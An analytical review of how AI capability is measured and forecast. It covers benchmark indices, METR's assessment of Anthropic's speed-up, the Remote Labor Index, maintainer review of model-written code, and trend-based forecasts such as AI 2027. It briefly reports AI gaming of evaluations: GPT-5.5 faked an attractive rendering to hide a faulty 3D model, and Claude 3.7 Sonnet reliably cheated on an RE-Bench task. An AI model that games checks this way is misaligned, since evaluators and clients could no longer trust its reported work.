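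How long a later model takes to catch up depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek R1 passed several score thresholds only 4.3 months after o1-preview. But it did not match o1-preview on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has to write working code. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, neither an improved R1 nor any other open-weight model had matched it on WeirdML. Open-weight models had also taken more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on that test.

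An average over many benchmarks hides such differences. Suppose an open model trails the frontier by 0.1 units on three mathematics benchmarks and by 0.5 units on one vision benchmark. Its average gap is 0.2 units, or a little over four months, but it is two months behind in mathematics and 11 months behind in vision. A user who needs it to read diagrams will have to wait much longer than four months.

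The average also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If the makers of the vision test had published it as two tests, it would count twice, and the same model would be almost six months behind. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their method uses each benchmark's overall score instead of the results on individual questions. They also think their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

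Even among the leading closed models, a single ability score leaves out a lot about how models do on particular tasks. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted. On GeoBench, where a model works out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Anthropic could therefore reach a given level before Google in software but after it in vision.

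### Whether the index would reveal a speed-up

Because the scale covers years of progress, researchers can use it to look for a point where models' ability starts to rise faster. Ho and colleagues tested how soon they would notice such a change. They simulated models whose ability rose by 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and twice as fast afterwards, with random errors added. They also simulated benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old rate. Then they fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' simulated scores, without specifying where the bend was.

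With moderate errors, and if all models sped up together, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise in the scores affected detection time far more than anything else. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no speed-up, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If 10 out of 100 periods contained a real doubling and the method caught them all, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

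On the real data, the method put the bend in April 2024. The pace was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast, just below the threshold of a doubling.

Epoch AI revisited the question in April 2026, fitting eight possible trend shapes to four measures of ability. It judged the shapes mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

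On the fourth measure, WeirdML, one straight line fitted best, so progress had not sped up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes the strongest claim of a recent speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

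METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the result thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At that rate, an improvement that used to take the company a year would take 6.3 months, with an interval of 4.3 to 8 months. Based on all its evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

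The estimate includes models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got the higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models. Outsiders who tested only public models would see less of the change.

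The choice of method makes an even bigger difference. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative analyses, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. According to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the findings, almost all the alternative analyses still gave around two times.

The public has one graph and must take METR's word for the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted, in METR's words, "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence allows several interpretations,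 and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to put it together.

Infobae lists other reservations from the assessment. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. METR also says its figure could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

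METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI models improve through better methods and more computation. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

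In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well. But METR regards those polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. Cotra's figure could also easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

### A jump, a late start, or easier tasks

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life explanation for long tasks, thinks METR's graph may show a one-time jump in ability. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a single jump. 80,000 Hours reports that when Ord allows for this jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

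A one-time jump in an index can look like a faster pace of progress. Suppose an index that used to rise ten points a year rises 19 in one year. Progress may have become 1.9 times as fast, or it may have become 1.4 times as fast, which gives 14 points, with a single jump of five points on top. Both explanations fit that year equally well, but the index would rise another 19 points the next year under the first and 14 under the second. The jump would shorten the wait for a model to solve a particular task by about four months, once, while a faster pace would shorten every later wait as well.

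dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the line after it was still 1.63 times as steep as the line before. So a jump alone doesn't seem to explain the scores, although it could account for a good part of the increase. With so few models after the jump, and such wide margins of error, dprkay also leaves open that the bend is mostly noise.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the index is the only part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and isn't the main reason for METR's conclusion. This is true, and 80,000 Hours adds that the hidden evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. But people outside METR and Anthropic can't use evidence they haven't seen to decide between 1.4 and 1.9.

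A different explanation is that Anthropic sped up later than OpenAI. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the industry's speedup in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace of improvement didn't increase then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, about the same increase as OpenAI's. The ordinary index shows this change without including any unreleased models. Each company has therefore doubled its own pace once, rather than the frontier as a whole doubling its pace twice. Large-scale training of models to reason may have caused both changes.

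METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account. The industry's pace before October 2025 already included OpenAI's speed-up, so the increase after that date was smaller. METR suggests two other explanations for the smaller number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced by it.

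The distinction matters because the failure-to-solve lag ends when any company's model solves the task. If Anthropic has mainly been catching up with OpenAI, its catch-up lag has shrunk a great deal, but the time until some model solves a task has shrunk less. The 1.4 figure is therefore more relevant to the failure-to-solve lag, though it may be too low, since other developers also have unreleased models that METR's work inside Anthropic would not have covered.

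We can infer little from these figures about work that a program can't grade. As Naam points out, automatic scoring favours clear-cut problems over messier ones, and an index built from benchmarks scored this way has the same bias, no matter how it combines them.

The index can also miss progress on checkable tasks. METR observes that models' mathematics scores have not begun to rise much faster, even though models have begun to solve Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. FrontierMath's hardest tier can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, so a model that can prove a famous conjecture may score no higher there than one that can't.

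## What records of real work show

Ordinary work is messier than most benchmarks. Lee points out that one task at work often depends on others, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Models could therefore pass a test long before they can do the work it imitates. The essayist Richard Hanania writes that people who predicted rapid progress in AI were clearly right, which makes the lack of visible effects on growth and jobs more puzzling.

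### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from paid jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on the freelancing platform Upwork and kept 43. They excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that reviewers couldn't easily inspect in a browser, such as back-end programming. They bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers for $41 each on average. From 550 projects, they removed those that required contact with a client, produced files that reviewers couldn't open, or had other problems. The final set, which includes a few projects from elsewhere, has 240 projects in 23 categories, such as architecture, animation,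 product design and data analysis.

A project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's own result. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average was 28.9 hours because some projects took more than 100.

An AI agent receives the brief and files and delivers its work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as fulfilling the brief equally well. Each judgement takes about 11 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

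The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this shows little about their reliability because almost every AI result failed. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of results at random would agree 95% of the time. Agents now succeed more often, so agreement will be a better test of the judges.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects (2.5%). Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 46% of results, missing parts in 36% (some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes), and corrupted or unusable files in 18%.

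| Results published | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The two middle rows come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the last from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5's score covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model during the test. Even if it had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

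Some of the rise came from a better harness. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the agents in the July test worked with a second agent that acted as a demanding client, checked the files against the brief and sent faulty work back. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the same help and completed only 6.3% and 8.3%, so the harness can't be the main reason for Fable 5's score. In November, Fable 5.2 was again well ahead. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

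If Fable 5.2 can also do the six projects that Manus completed, it can do about 40% of those that Manus failed. That is less than half, so the median time from failure to solution on these projects is more than a year if we count only the best agent at each date. Other agents may have completed some of the rest.

Nobody could have predicted these waits from how long the projects take people. 新智元 reports that projects that take people longer were not harder for the agents, unlike in programming. Mazeika and colleagues describe failures that may explain this. Agents often went wrong when they had to look at or listen to their own work to notice a mistake, as in architecture and game development, and short projects can require this as well as long ones.

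The index also still depends on human judges. In a trial, AI judges ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. They would have given GPT-5.5 close to 18%, more than Fable 5's true result. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was faulty, and a judge had to open that model to notice.

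### Code that passes its tests

METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would accept code that had passed the benchmark's tests. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models from mid-2024 to September 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for strict and inconsistent reviewing. A model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

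Even after this correction, maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. On average, maintainers scored the models 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader did. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Models would close the 24-point gap, going from 36% to 60%, in about seven months if the odds of success on SWE-bench Verified grow 5.8-fold a year, as Kaliaperumal estimates. METR also doubts that the gap reflects a fixed limit on ability. Human programmers revise their work after a review, whereas the models had one attempt, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so maintainers might judge code that models write in late 2026 quite differently.

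Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write them to check one particular fix, so they may reject other correct fixes. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. The maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

### Research work at OpenAI and Epoch AI

AI companies also have records of how AI agents perform on work that the companies' own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rates vary greatly by kind of work.

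| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. Those for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

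A task counts as a success if the agent finishes it without anyone stepping in, and its length is the time a person would have needed. OpenAI estimates both success and length. When a researcher gives a job to an agent, there is normally no human attempt to time. Success is also harder to recognise. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

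OpenAI warns that the rates may have risen partly because staff changed what they delegate. In an invented example, agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring jobs and 25% for coding jobs. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of delegated jobs, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents have not improved.

Researchers who see agents succeed may also trust them with harder work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the progress. OpenAI's researchers delegate much more than they used to. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average researcher's agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, an elevenfold increase. To separate the effect of better models from the effect of different tasks, OpenAI would have to give a sample of the March tasks to the October models.

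Agents can be valuable even if they fail half the time. An agent that completes most of a task may save a researcher a lot of time and still count as having failed. OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep using agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading a task is easier than finishing it alone. Anthropic also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution given the experience with AI judges on the Remote Labor Index.

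Epoch AI set a higher standard when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task. When the models did research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

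The models came closer to the standard than a score of zero suggests. When graded against the standard by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. As in the debate experiment, a model can meet most of the requirements and still fail every time. Gaining a few more points could therefore turn many failures into successes, though those points may be the hardest to gain. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index, so the 17-point difference between them is also a reason for caution when predicting usefulness from benchmarks.

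### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to argue that forecasts based on tests greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. OpenAI published such data, and Google published similar data when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on tests are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times longer, and six hours for Google, or 41 times longer.

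The higher success rate has a practical justification. Marcus had already complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the usual 50% threshold is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is unreliability. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests. Suppose one delegated task in ten is impossible, for instance because the researcher left out a necessary file. To complete 80% of all tasks, the agent must then complete 89% of the possible ones. On METR's logistic curve with a β of 1, that cuts the 80% horizon in half. If one task in five is impossible, even an agent that instantly completes all the others succeeds on only 80% of tasks, so there is no meaningful horizon to report.

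METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its tests, but a company's records are bound to contain some. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and finds that the size of this correction has little effect on the overall conclusions.

A bigger problem is that METR's hours are for newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's may be for researchers who know it well and would finish the same job much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of ten but notes that the gaps of 33 and 41 times are well above that. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers gave a factor of 5 to 18, so familiarity with the project could explain either a small part of the gap or most of it. If the factor is ten, a gap of about three times remains at OpenAI and four times at Google.

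The nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation, based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the capability index. The rule may well hold for later models, but the longest 80% horizon in METR's early estimates was about four hours, so nobody has tested it at nine hours.

Even at face value, Naam's 33-fold gap implies a wait of only about 18 months, since it equals five doublings and METR's recent rate is one every 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks in February 2025, so by this measure OpenAI's agents in October 2026 were about 20 months behind the test results. If the difference between newcomers and insiders accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is only about six months.

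### A later start or a slower rise

Those waits are right only if models improve as fast at real work as they do on tests. Suppose the horizon for real work is five doublings behind the horizon on tests. If both double every 3.6 months, models will do at work in 18 months what they do on tests today, and the delay will still be 18 months when tasks are ten times longer. If the horizon for real work doubles only every seven months while the test horizon keeps its pace, models will take 35 months to reach today's test level at work, and each further doubling will add 3.4 months to the delay.

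Neither a single comparison of the two horizons nor a growing gap in hours can distinguish these cases. For example, if the horizon grows from one hour to eight hours on tests and from six minutes to 48 minutes at work, the gap widens from 54 minutes to more than seven hours, but the delay in months stays the same.

METR's study of maintainers offers weak evidence that their acceptance rate is rising more slowly than the automatic score. It grew by 9.6 percentage points a year less, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level, shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that led when they came out, and was reversed in one of the three projects. Acceptance would also grow more slowly in percentage points if maintainers always accepted the same share of what passes the tests. If that share were half, a rise from 40% to 60% on the tests would become a rise from 20% to 30%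 with maintainers, although both scores would have grown by half.

Naam makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the test-based trend predicts. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a longer period. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At success rates in this range, the length of task they could complete therefore more than doubled in seven months.

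Fitting METR's kind of curve to the rates for both lengths, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's internal version of the capability index rose at 16.4 points a year, according to TechRadar. At that rate, by the five-point rule, the 80% horizon should have grown almost fourfold in those seven months. The table shows that it hardly moved, which supports Naam, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, not far behind the trend.

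The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to less than eight. Naam's claim rests on OpenAI's month-by-month data, which should be better evidence than this calculation, but four months is a short period. On METR's own tasks, the 80% horizon grew slowly for most of 2025 and then rose quickly in early 2026. Google has published data for only one period, so its figures can't show growth.

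People who defend the test-based trend mostly defend its slope. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even if all their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead, within a decade, to agents that can do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. ErnestScribbler's recalculation supports them, since it hardly changed the doubling time. Naam agrees that exponential growth makes up for large differences in level, and that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. These are good replies to the claim that the horizons are too long, but not to the claim that models improve more slowly on real work, because the checks behind them use METR's tasks.

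According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. This is a plausible reason for slower improvement at some kinds of work. Models' performance on such work might therefore keep falling further behind their test scores, even if it catches up quickly elsewhere.

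The Remote Labor Index shows that success rates can rise quickly even when people have to judge the results. The odds of completing a project grew 27-fold in about a year, compared with 5.8-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified. The starting estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six successes by Manus, but even if Manus's true success rate was 5%, the odds grew 13-fold. Better harnesses account for some of the growth, and freelance projects with a complete brief are still easier to hand over than most work at a research institute.

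## Forecasts made by extending trends

If the odds of an agent completing a Remote Labor Index project keep growing 27-fold a year, the best agent's completion rate will rise from 41.3% now to 90% by about September 2027. If the odds grow only 5.8-fold a year, as on SWE-bench Verified, that will take until spring 2028. Published forecasts work in much the same way. A forecaster picks a measure, assumes it will keep rising at a certain rate, and calculates when it will reach a chosen level. Some of the forecast dates have passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

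### Extending scores along a curve

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) tested six ways to predict benchmark scores. Two are one-step methods, which predict a score directly from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The other four are two-step methods, which use the date or the computation to predict a general measure of ability, and then use that measure to predict the score. The measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

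All six methods fit an S-shaped curve to the scores. A straight line would eventually predict more than 100%, and would miss the slow start and slow finish that are common on benchmarks. With the same function σ as in the capability index, a one-step forecast from the release date is

score = σ(*a* × date + *b*)

and a two-step forecast is

ability = *c* × date + *d*

score = σ(*e* × ability + *f*)

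Substituting the first of these two lines into the second gives σ(*ec* × date + *ed* + *f*), the same kind of curve as before. The extra step lets the forecaster use more data, however. Many leading models have an Elo rating but no score on a particular benchmark, and weaker models can help show how ability relates to scores.

For the test, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores on six benchmarks, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for models that set a record, in percentage points:

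| Method | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The actual forecasts use the second-best method, from release date through Elo, because Elo ratings exist for almost all frontier models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the small errors are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

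The researchers made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast assumes a simple harness, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The high-elicitation forecast follows the best public results, which reached 62.2% with the same model.

| Benchmark | Harness | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | January 2028 |
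| SWE-bench Verified | Best public | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Simple | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Best public | 66% | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of harness moves the date for 90% by almost two years.

In Kaliaperumal's series of record scores, the best SWE-bench result at the start of 2026 was 76.8%, about ten points below the high forecast. The record rose from 85.1% in late April to 97.0% in late July, passing 87% three to six months later than predicted. It passed 90% one to four months late, well within that forecast's 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

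That is a good result for a forecast from early 2025, though it was unexpectedly too optimistic. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had fitted them mostly to models that predate reasoning models. The error may come partly from differences between harnesses, since Kaliaperumal's series gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.0% rather than 62.2%.

The paper also forecasts scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches the human experts. It predicts a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1 in December 2026, but the 95% interval for reaching 1 runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

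Epoch AI projected that FrontierMath scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in June, so the projection looks correct and even cautious, but its success may have depended on corrections Epoch AI had just made to the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about half of the problems on the original version in March. If a third of those original problems had fatal errors, no model could have scored much above 67%, however good it was.

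### Extending the time horizon to a target

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its supplement on timing, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

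The simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizon, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. The forecast then depends on the target horizon and the doubling time.

The target is largely a matter of judgement. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would have to handle real projects that take the best engineers six months, and converted this to ten years on METR's scale, presumably because METR's tasks are cleaner and its testers slower than the best engineers. Lifland's 80% interval for the target ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a target of 1.5 months.

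The forecast used a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months, about 3.5 months for models since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.

Lifland also gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The idea is that people who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is a bigger step. AI might be similar, though neither was sure.

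In working time, 1.5 months is 250 hours, a thousand times as long as 15 minutes, so models need about ten doublings to get there. Ten years takes 16.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n* − 1)) = 10*D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

The following dates come from these assumptions alone:

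| Doubling time in March 2025 | 1.5-month target, steady doublings | 1.5-month target, faster doublings | Ten-year target, steady doublings | Ten-year target, faster doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | April 2027 | July 2026 | August 2028 | December 2026 |
| 4.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 9 months | September 2032 | February 2030 | June 2037 | May 2031 |

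Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release. They then ran many simulations with different values. The median result was 2027 for both, but Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039.

With steady doublings, every extra month of doubling time delays the date by ten months for the shorter target and 16 months for the longer one. If each doubling is faster than the last, the target matters much less, because the total wait cannot exceed 10*D*. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. The starting horizon also matters little. A model that started at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes would reach the 1.5-month target only seven months later.

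This is a serious weakness, because a forecast of AI progress should depend heavily on how capable AI is today. Lifland replied in a May 2025 update that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also think it less likely that doublings are getting faster. In the updated model, the probability of faster doublings starts lower and rises as the horizon grows.

METR's measurements have since fallen both below and above the steady 4.5-month trend. The trend implied an 80% horizon of nearly an hour and a half by February 2026, but METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 63 minutes. It implied about two hours by April, but the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, which is close to the limit of what METR could measure.

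A wrong growth rate can cause a much larger error over a longer period. In 2020 Cotra predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would need and how fast the supply was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the forecast held up very well, but that its central date in the 2050s now looks about 20 years too late. The main error was in how fast improved methods increase the effective amount of computation, which Cotra put at about 30% a year. Later data suggested 200%. If computation itself grows 3.6-fold a year, the effective amount takes nine years to grow a millionfold at the first rate and less than six at the second.

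### Adding delays for what a benchmark leaves out

Lifland and Jurkovic put more effort into a second method, "benchmarks and gaps", and Lifland trusted it more. It estimates when AI will saturate RE-Bench, then adds time for everything a superhuman coder must do that RE-Bench doesn't test.

One forecast extended the trend in record scores on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. It left out one task because models could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. It defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person could achieve in eight hours per task. The record at the time was about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 some time in 2026.

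Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to score only 1 on RE-Bench by the end of that year. Both groups fitted S-shaped curves, but to different data. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the best of several attempts, while Pimpale and colleagues used scores that METR had obtained with little elicitation effort. They also assumed different maximum scores, 2.0 and 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that changing the maximum by 0.25 moves the saturation date by about half a year.

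The delays below are in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| What the AI must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines instead of 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
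| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The AI company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working 30 times faster, at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The totals are only a rough guide, because the simulation draws each delay from a wide range instead of adding up the medians. It also shortens these delays in calendar time, on the assumption that AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

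The first delay is based on the doubling time of the horizon, and the delay for speed and cost is based on past falls in the price of AI. The other delays are based on much less evidence. For large codebases, Lifland guessed that the increase in size was equivalent to two doublings of task length, at about three months each, and then halved the total because nothing else about the tasks was getting harder.

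The estimates for working without feedback are even rougher. RE-Bench lets a model check its score at any time, so Lifland first guessed that losing some of this help would delay progress by one to 18 months. Lifland then multiplied this by two to ten, because harder cases offer even less feedback, and by 10–50%, because a model that can manage huge projects must already have solved much of the problem. OpenAI's o3-mini combined these ranges into an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to Lifland.

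Jurkovic had some direct evidence from METR's data, in which models reached a given success rate on messy tasks seven months later than on clean ones for tasks longer than an hour, and 15 months later for shorter tasks. Jurkovic still settled on three months, expecting earlier progress to cover much of the gap.

The FutureSearch forecasters, who also took part in the project, gave a median date of 2032 for a superhuman coder, compared with Lifland's 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027. They argued that an AI without clear feedback must work out what dozens of people in an organisation want, while those people keep changing their minds. They also thought that companies might need large amounts of artificial training data before models could handle very large codebases.

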